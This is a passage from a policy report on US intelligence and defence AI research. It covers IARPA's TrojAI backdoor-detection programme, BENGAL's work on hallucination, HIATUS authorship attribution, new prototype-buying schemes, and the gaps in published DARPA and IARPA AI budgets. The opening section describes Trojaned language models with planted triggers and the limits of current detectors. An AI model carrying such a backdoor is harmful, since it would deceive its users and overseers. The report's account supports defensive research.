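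"Obsolete" was therefore too strong for Trojans with a fixed phrase and a fixed response, which newer scanners often find, but it is still fair for Trojans that respond to a subject or a task. Better tests may narrow this gap. *ToxScreen* (2026) introduces a collection of about 800 Trojaned language models with up to 70 billion weights, compared with 9 billion for TrojAI's largest. It scores defences on whether they recover the planted trigger.

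### Who has used the work

The final report has a section on commercial and government impact, but it names no agency or company that has adopted a TrojAI detector. Most of the section warns about what a Trojan could do to a power grid or on a battlefield. An intelligence agency might use a detector without saying so, but the publicly known results are scientific. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced more than 150 publications and that other researchers treated the programme's data as something of a standard. He hoped that some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, a reference to the American company that tests electrical goods for safety. He also hoped that the techniques would lead to antivirus software for models already in use.

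The report makes a similar main recommendation, that a dedicated red team or certification body should test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. It also advises organisations to check where their data and models come from, filter inputs and keep monitoring models in service, because no single safeguard is enough. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) connects the advice about origins to widely used Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose developers are legally required to support state intelligence work when asked.

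The report lists speech models, larger language models, reasoning models and agents that act on their own as subjects for future research, since TrojAI covered none of them properly. IARPA has since asked for new poisoning detectors in one of its 2026 programmes.

Reese and colleagues also admit that the programme attracted fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. This may have made detection somewhat less accurate, because combined detectors gained much of their advantage from mixing different teams' methods, and more outsiders would probably have brought more methods.

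## IARPA's language-model programmes and its turn to faster buying

Analysts who use language models are more likely to run into ordinary faults, such as invented facts, than the sabotage TrojAI looked for. IARPA's BENGAL programme studies those faults. HIATUS, an earlier programme, develops software to identify who wrote a text and software to disguise the author. In 2026 IARPA also began buying prototypes from companies, hoping to get tools to analysts sooner than research programmes can.

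### BENGAL: the ordinary faults of language models

BENGAL is short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. IARPA presented it to bidders in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and asked for research on bias, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information and unreliable sources.

*BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023), a briefing by the programme's first manager, defines bias as anything that promotes or suppresses relevant content and so misleads the user. For example, a model might describe a border dispute only as one side sees it. IARPA wanted tools to measure such bias. It also wanted to use bias to help analysts notice views they had overlooked, by having a model interpret an event as a particular group would.

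One way to prevent hallucinations (invented facts) is to let a model state only what a trusted document supports, but this also stops it from drawing conclusions, which is much of an analyst's job. For example, if one report says that a factory has doubled its electricity use and another says that it is hiring night guards, a useful model would suggest that the factory now runs around the clock, though neither report says so. IARPA therefore wants BENGAL to produce methods that catch hallucinations but allow reasonable inferences.

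Leaks can be indirect. A military unit's orders for winter clothing, its flight bookings and its request for interpreters may each be harmless, but together they could reveal where it is going. The draft call, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), suggests software that detects when the answers to a user's questions could together reveal a secret, or that makes a model "unlearn" sensitive material. The teams are not allowed to use classified data, so they must test their methods on imitations of it.

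Analysts sometimes have to use unreliable sources because they have nothing better. The call is for ways to judge how far to trust a source, whether other sources back it up and what its author may be trying to achieve.

By 2026 IARPA had dropped bias from the list. The current programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, lists only the other three topics and gives no reason for the change. It also omits the earlier requirement that intelligence applications avoid "unwarranted biases". The programme has kept its name, but the page now mentions bias only as a fault in the sources a model processes.

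IARPA calls BENGAL a "super seedling", a two-year effort with at most $4 million for each team. McKinnon described the goal as taking an idea "from disbelief to doubt". Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the work. If each leads one team, total funding is at most $20 million.

Each team chooses its own problem, data, measures and targets, and Los Alamos National Laboratory checks the results. This gives the teams freedom in a field that changes quickly, but without a shared task it will be hard to tell whose method works best. A team may also choose a test that makes its method look better than it is, much as TrojAI's first set of large language models did for that programme's detectors.

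### Catching invented facts

Columbia leads a BENGAL project called CEDAR, which includes researchers at the University of Illinois. The Illinois group studies how consistent a model's answers are as its temperature changes, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words (Adams, 2026, *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*). The pattern helps separate stable knowledge from lucky guesses, and the researchers say it works better than entropy, a standard measure of how varied the answers are. No method yet catches a model that is confidently wrong at every temperature, which is a serious gap because such an answer looks just like a correct one.

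The group also found that models are more likely to agree with earlier statements in a conversation if those statements are attributed to people. It is now trying to reduce this effect by attributing the statements to software agents instead. As of June 2026, the project had given no figures for either finding, and IARPA has published no scores for any BENGAL team.

Other research on the same problems does have figures. At IBM, before BENGAL's work began, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, developed a method that splits an answer into single claims and retrieves passages relevant to each. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim, and the method combines the estimates. In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages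 are reliable and the claim started with even odds, the probability that it is true is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

FactReasoner gives each passage a 1% chance of being wrong, which raises the result to 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises it to 0.59, so the method now accepts the claim.

Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had marked each claim as supported or not. The best versions misjudged the share of supported claims by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for FactScore, an earlier method. The improvement can require many more calls to a language model. A biography contained about 31 claims, and the method retrieved up to three passages for each, so comparing every claim with every passage could take nearly 2,900 calls, while a simpler checker needs about 31.

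A model can also mislead without inventing anything, by stating as fact something its sources dispute. In *ConflictScore*, a study by the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three language models 100 questions and documents that disagreed about the answers. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the models' answers had at least one document in favour and one against. A claim that acknowledged the disagreement could avoid having a document counted against it, because a document that supported any part of a claim counted as in favour.

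Asking the models for balanced answers lowered these shares by less than two percentage points, and a stronger request made one model worse. The disagreement was usually lopsided, with about 15% to 17% of the relevant documents contradicting a claim on average. An analyst may still need to know about those documents, since they could include the only source with direct knowledge.

### HIATUS: identifying an author and hiding one

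ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022) announced HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) in September 2022. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024), identifying authors could help the intelligence agencies fight malicious information campaigns and spot counterintelligence risks, while hiding their identities could protect people whose writing puts them in danger. Defense One (2022) reported that McKinnon, who also managed this programme, hoped it would also help combat human trafficking.

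Both jobs start by turning a text into a style vector, a list of numbers that describe the writer's habits. *IARPA HIATUS* (Fegley and McCormack, 2022), a presentation for possible bidders, suggests measuring average sentence length, range of vocabulary and the frequency of common function words. Charles River Analytics' *AUTHOR*, a system developed for the programme, also measures grammar, such as how often a writer uses the passive voice. The most useful habits are those a person keeps in every kind of writing. If the vector relies on other habits, the software may attribute two emails to the same author merely because both are emails.

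A common way to compare two style vectors, u and v, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers. The result is 1 if the two patterns match and −1 if they are opposites. The invented numbers below show how far each habit is above or below the average writer's, in standard deviations.

| Text | Sentence length | Passive voice | Use of "however" | Similarity to Ann | Similarity to Ben |
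|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's known writing | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Ben's known writing | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Anonymous text | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0.96 | −0.61 |
| Anonymous text, rewritten | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The anonymous text is probably Ann's. To hide this, a privacy system shortens the sentences and adds some passive verbs while trying to keep the meaning. Ann is now safer, but the text looks like Ben's. A careless disguise could therefore put an innocent person under suspicion.

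HIATUS tests attribution systems and privacy systems against each other on sequestered documents in several languages. Attribution systems have to find texts by the same author in a large collection. Privacy systems have to make the opposing teams' attribution systems fail, so they cannot succeed just by disguising the writing habits their own developers thought of.

Writers have many habits to disguise. In IARPA's *HIATUS*, an article about the programme, McKinnon says that 100 people asked to explain in writing how to open a door would probably give nearly 100 different answers. The disguise also has to last, because a dissident's essay may stay online for years and a later attribution system could recognise its author even if every system in the programme had failed to.

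If an attribution system wrongly matches one author in a thousand, a search through 100,000 authors will produce about 100 false suspects. IARPA required the systems to explain their answers so that users could check the evidence for a match, but experience with XAI suggests that some users will accept a wrong match if the explanation is persuasive.

The programme began in late 2022 and was due to last 45 months, until about the middle of 2026. Six organisations led the research teams. IARPA (2025) describes the collection of English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian documents that the programme used. IARPA's public descriptions give no scores for the attribution systems or the privacy systems, so it is not clear which were ahead.

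GSA, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, features HIATUS on its identity management site and says the work also covers detecting AI-written text. Chatbots have probably made it harder to identify a text's author since 2022, because anyone can now ask one to rewrite a message, and people who use one to polish their prose may lose some of their own writing habits.

### Five programmes that buy prototypes

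IARPA released five AI programmes in April 2026 under a new arrangement, the Emerging Technology Accelerator. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes their aims:

| Programme | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | Help engineers design circuits, with an assistant that reads diagrams and datasheets and suggests components |
| COSMIC | Answer intelligence questions, with an AI agent that uses commercial satellite data and public location information |
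| DECIPHER | Detect new slang, jargon and coded language, define it from context and track how its meaning changes |
| LocUS | Work out where someone filmed a video from its sound and images |
| MOVES | Assess neurological conditions from video |

MOVES could help doctors examine patients remotely. Smith also mentions "broader intelligence use cases" without naming any, but an obvious one would be judging a foreign leader's health from television appearances.

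In a typical IARPA research programme, several teams spend three to five years on a problem that may turn out to have no solution. In the Accelerator, IARPA pays for prototypes, which companies are supposed to build quickly and improve in stages. It uses "other transactions", which fall outside the normal procurement rules. A project qualifies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- A nonprofit research institution or a "non-traditional" contractor, meaning a firm outside the usual circle of defence suppliers, has a significant part in it.
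- All the significant participants from outside the federal government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- At least a third of the money comes from non-federal sources.

A large defence company can therefore still take part, for example by giving a start-up a significant share of the work.

### The Solutions Marketplace

In July 2026 IARPA launched the Solutions Marketplace, an online platform where companies offer technology to the intelligence agencies. Companies could use it from 1 August, according to *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026). *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) says it will take submissions until the end of July 2027 and collect them monthly. Agencies can browse offers that have already passed a review and move towards a contract without starting a new competition.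 One submission can lead to contracts with several agencies.

The Marketplace's call covers cybersecurity and AI security, including the detection of data poisoning. Detection will test what faster buying can achieve, because companies can't sell tools that nobody knows how to build. TrojAI's detectors failed on its last set of language models, and newer scanners have only partly solved the problem. IARPA can at least check sellers' claims on the thousands of TrojAI models it has from years of slower research.

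### Speed against open research

BENGAL is good evidence for the change to faster buying. IARPA issued the formal call in November 2023. In 2024, Hansen, of the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that the agency had chosen its performers and that the programme had begun that year, but IARPA now gives 2026 as the start. On that schedule, analysts will wait until about 2028 for the finished software, more than four years after the call, and language models have already changed greatly since the call was issued. But different contracts would have helped only if contracting caused the delay, and IARPA has not explained the delay.

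The main drawback of faster buying may be less open research. In its 2022 slides for HIATUS bidders, IARPA promised to publish peer-reviewed results and data wherever possible. When it announced the five Accelerator programmes, it emphasised quick delivery and did not mention publishing data. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their data and methods private. If they do, outsiders will find it harder to check the tools or build on them in the way that researchers could with TrojAI's models.

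Quick purchases make sense for a circuit-design assistant, which engineers can try and reject if it is poor. They are riskier for a poisoning detector, since a buyer may not notice what it misses. So far IARPA is running the BENGAL research programme alongside the Accelerator, but it is a small agency, and time spent reviewing companies' offers leaves less for research.

### IARPA's future

IARPA presented the Accelerator as part of ODNI 2.0, the reorganisation that Tulsi Gabbard began as director of national intelligence. IARPA's director, Russell Miller, wants the agency to be the intelligence community's "front door" for new technology.

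Congress has considered deeper cuts to IARPA's parent office. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would close several of the office's units and move the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department's university. IARPA does not appear in the bill's list of closures or its section headings, so the committee apparently did not plan to close or restructure it.

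The list includes the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, whose job is to help the agencies adopt commercial technology. Closing it would remove a possible rival for the role Miller wants, and could push IARPA further towards buying.

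## Why there is no full public figure for the agencies' AI spending

Official reports left out DARPA's AI budget in 2019 and 2020, but the White House has since started publishing figures for the agency's unclassified AI research. The fiscal 2026 figure, a request for $241.8 million, covers only part of DARPA's AI work, and IARPA publishes no figure.

### A footnote from 2019

The claim of secrecy seems to come from a footnote. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across federal agencies, reports to Congress each year on spending on computing research. It sorts the money into subject categories called Program Component Areas. AI first became one of them in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019). (A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal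 2020 began in October 2019.)

The council counted $973.5 million in requests by civilian agencies for AI research. For the Pentagon and DARPA, its table had only dashes and a note that the figures were "not publicly available". Elsewhere in the report, the council wrote that the figures "were not available" and that DARPA "reported no investments for AI". It did not explain whether the government was withholding the figures, nobody had compiled them, or DARPA had not sent them in.

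Secrecy alone is not a convincing explanation. The same report listed DARPA's $217.2 million request for cybersecurity research, a subject at least as sensitive. It also named AI Next and Explainable AI among DARPA's AI programmes, and DARPA had already announced that AI Next would cost more than $2 billion. The Pentagon may not have been ready to use the new method for counting AI research, which the council and the agencies had only just worked out.

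The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) repeated the footnote. GovWin, a service that tracks government contracts, reported in its article *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) that the Pentagon's AI figures were new in the council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022).

Changes like this can make spending appear to rise sharply. The National Science and Technology Council's 2020 report lists DARPA's request for all computing research as $334.1 million for fiscal 2021. The council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists DARPA's total for fiscal 2023 as $1,358.7 million, about four times as much. But the later total included $334.9 million for AI and $700.9 million for electronics, and the earlier one included neither. Without those two categories, the later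 total was $322.9 million, slightly less than the 2021 request.

### What the published figures show

The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), published in May 2026. Combined with the 2024 report, they give this record for DARPA's AI category, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted or estimated | Actual |
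|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 334.9 |
| 2024 | – | 346.6 | 322.3 |
| 2025 | 313.8 | 323.9 | – |
| 2026 | 241.8 | – | – |

A request is what the president asks Congress for. The enacted and estimated figures are based on what Congress approved. "Actual" means the final budget authority, which is the amount the agency had permission to commit, not the amount it paid out. Even the "actual" figures therefore do not show exactly what DARPA spent on AI in a given year.

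DARPA's 2026 request is 25% below its 2025 estimate. The council says most categories fell across the government because agencies usually end up with more than they request in high-priority fields, and because they are looking for savings. The first reason explains little of DARPA's fall, since its 2026 request is also 23% below its 2025 request.

DARPA planned to increase its total computing research spending from $1,363.0 million to $1,469.6 million, because spending on electronics would grow by $270 million. AI's share of the total would fall from 24% to 16%. This does not necessarily mean DARPA was losing interest in AI, since its programmes end after a few years and new ones may start later. The council attributed the smaller cut requested for 2025 to the end of five programmes, including GARD.

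### The $44 million reported for 2023

GovWin's figure for DARPA's AI funds in fiscal 2023 does not fit the other published figures. GovWin reported that the funds "decreased to $44M", but the council later put the actual amount at $334.9 million, more than seven times as much.

A change of definition probably does not explain the jump. The National Science and Technology Council revised most of its categories for fiscal 2023, but it did so for the same report that GovWin was describing, so the new definitions should already have applied to the $44 million. Normal updates are also far too small to explain it. Between the 2024 and 2026 reports, DARPA's AI figure for 2024 fell by 7% and its figure for 2025 rose by 3%.

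GovWin may have mistaken the size of a cut for the amount that remained. The council usually explains changes by stating how much a category gained or lost, and a $44 million cut would fit GovWin's explanation that several AI programmes were winding down. The larger figure is also more plausible given the AI Next campaign, which GovWin says was due to end in fiscal 2024. Its $2 billion, spread evenly over the six fiscal years from 2019 to 2024, is about $333 million a year. This does not prove that GovWin made a mistake, but the $44 million figure is poor evidence that DARPA's AI research nearly stopped in 2023 and then recovered.

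### AI research in other categories

The AI category is narrower than its name suggests. Under the rules in the council's 2019 report, agencies should count a project as AI only if AI is its main subject. The examples draw some fine distinctions:

| Counted as AI | Counted in another category |
|---|---|
| General methods for machine vision | Robots, even if they use machine vision |
| Protecting AI systems from attacks that exploit their particular weaknesses | Using AI to improve cybersecurity |
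| Methods for processing language | Human-machine interaction, even if it involves some language processing |
| Chips designed for neural networks | General research on brain-like computing |

These rules prevent the council from counting the same dollar twice, but they also move a lot of AI research out of the AI category. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, used AI to protect ordinary software, so it would probably count as cybersecurity. DARPA's cybersecurity category was $185.4 million in 2024 and an estimated $261.9 million in 2025, with $195.6 million requested for 2026. The public tables do not show how much of this paid for AI.

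Even research entirely about AI, such as GARD, could be counted partly outside the AI category. The National Science and Technology Council cited the end of GARD as one reason for cuts in both DARPA's AI category and its data management category in 2025, so some of GARD's money must have been in data management. The council also attributed both cuts partly to the end of Machine Common Sense, which aimed to give computers everyday knowledge, and of a programme on AI that works with human teams.

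The council publishes a second table of AI research in other categories. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that the reports cover, calls this research the "AI crosscut" and the money in the AI category "core AI". The crosscut can be larger than core AI. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had $290.3 million of core AI in 2024 and another $979.8 million in the crosscut. Across all agencies, the crosscut added $1,674.3 million to a core of $2,237.0 million.

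DARPA has no row in the 2026 report's crosscut table. In the 2024 report it had a row, but with a dash in every category except AI. One of those dashes was for data management, where some of GARD's money had been. A blank in these tables therefore does not necessarily mean that DARPA had no AI research in that category.

The rest of the Pentagon gives a rough idea of what might be missing from DARPA's figure. In 2024 it had $359.4 million of core AI and another $123.9 million in the crosscut, which added about a third. At the same ratio, DARPA's total would be about $433 million instead of $322.3 million. DARPA's true ratio could be quite different, because its research differs from that of the armed services and includes a lot of cybersecurity.

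DARPA also lists no money under robotics and autonomous systems or under human-machine interaction for 2024 to 2026, though in those years it was paying for AI pilots and for ITM's work on delegating decisions to algorithms. It may have counted these programmes as AI or left them out of the report. The categories it used add up to about a third of its $4.3 billion budget for 2026. Much of the rest has little to do with computing, but some could pay for AI.

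### Why the budget books do not settle the question

A reader could try to calculate a better total from DARPA's budget books, which explain its funding request to Congress. They are more detailed than the council's tables and describe many programmes, with an amount for each, such as the $10 million DARPA last requested for GARD.

The budget books are organised by program element, the unit in which the Pentagon presents its research budget to Congress. DARPA's program elements have included Defense Research Sciences, which pays for basic research, as well as Information and Communications Technology and Tactical Technology. AI work can appear in any of them. GARD was basic research, while software that flies a fighter is much closer to military use. To calculate a total, a reader would have to go through every element and decide which programmes to count as AI.

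Many programmes are only partly about AI, so the total depends heavily on the method. Suppose an agency has three programmes:

| Invented programme | Total cost | Part spent on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | $30 million | $30 million |
| Network defence | $50 million | $20 million |
| A new drone | $200 million | $10 million |

The total is $30 million if it counts only the programme that is mainly about AI, $60 million if it counts the AI part of every programme, and $280 million if it counts the full cost of every programme that uses AI. Each figure is correct under a different definition of AI spending. The second is closest to what most people mean by the term, but it is the hardest to calculate because somebody has to estimate how much of the drone programme is AI.

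The council's AI category is close to the first method, and adding the crosscut brings it closer to the second. Deltek, which owns GovWin, used the third method and got $20.9 billion for the whole Pentagon. That is more than 20 times the combined figure for the Pentagon and DARPA in any of the three years in the council's 2026 report, even including the crosscut. The council also counts only research spending.

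Deltek's figure could be useful to a company looking for customers, since any programme that uses AI might buy its software. But it is a poor measure of AI research because it can include the cost of a drone's wings and engine. The council's figure, by contrast, is too narrow. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas* also notes that agencies' AI budgets are broader than the tightly defined category.

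The public also cannot count classified AI spending, because budget documents do not describe classified programmes in enough detail to show which ones involve AI. A programme can also be partly classified, as SABER is. The total of SABER's announced contracts does not include the cost of the government team that carries out the attacks.

### IARPA: a participant without a figure

The National Science and Technology Council lists IARPA as a participant in the federal computing research programme, but none of the council's budget tables has a row for the agency. The council's 2019 report described TrojAI and another IARPA programme, SAILS, which aimed to keep attackers from extracting sensitive training data from AI models, but gave no cost for either. By 2024, IARPA had a representative on the committee that coordinates federal AI research.

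IARPA's funding is hidden because it is part of the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most of the work of the US intelligence agencies. Congress sets out the amounts in a classified schedule that accompanies its yearly intelligence bill and that the intelligence committees can read. The director of national intelligence has to publish the programme's total, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but IARPA's budget is so small that doubling it would not noticeably change that total.

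Outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost of a single IARPA programme, as with the likely ceiling of $20 million for BENGAL's research teams. But that figure excludes independent testing, and adding up such estimates would miss any classified programmes. Jason Matheny has said that IARPA avoids classified programmes where it can, which implies that it has had some.

Better definitions and a completed crosscut table would greatly improve the public figure for DARPA, but for IARPA the government would first have to decide to release a number.

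### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The main argument for secrecy is that rivals could work out the agencies' priorities from their budgets. American researchers already study China this way. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used public sources to estimate the Chinese government's spending on AI research. Chinese analysts can do the same with DARPA's figures, and would probably notice the planned shift from AI to electronics in 2026.

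But a rival would learn much less from a yearly total than from what the agencies already publish. For example, IARPA's call for proposals for TrojAI set out the problem, the rules and the targets, and the programme later released thousands of test models.

A stronger argument is that rivals could estimate secret spending by subtracting known public spending from a published total. Suppose IARPA published a budget of $100 million, and outsiders could trace $80 million to public programmes. They would know that about $20 million was going to something else. If that amount rose to $50 million the next year, they could guess that IARPA had started a large secret programme. The risk is greater for a small agency, because one new programme makes a bigger difference to its total. IARPA could reduce the risk by rounding the figure or publishing it several years late.

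Secrecy can also let exaggerated figures spread, which may influence how much other governments think they need to spend. CSET's provisional estimate was that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, well below some earlier claims. American spending could be exaggerated too, especially if people treat Deltek's $20.9 billion as a research budget.

Secrecy limits Congress less than it limits the public, because the relevant committees can see classified budgets. But even they lack a reliable total if nobody has compiled one. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had started an inventory of its AI activities but lacked a full plan for making it complete and accurate. Some of the uncertainty therefore came from poor record-keeping, which does not protect national security.

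The public figures are also published late. The president sent the 2026 request to Congress in May 2025, but the council's report on it did not appear until May 2026, more than seven months into the fiscal year. Until then, anyone who wanted to question the planned cut in DARPA's AI research would have had to find it in the budget books, programme by programme.

Even a complete total would not show what kind of AI the agencies were paying for. The council lists the security of AI systems, better human-AI collaboration and more capable AI among the aims of federal AI research, but does not divide the money between them. Its tables therefore cannot show whether DARPA spends more on protecting AI from attack or on training it to fly fighter jets.
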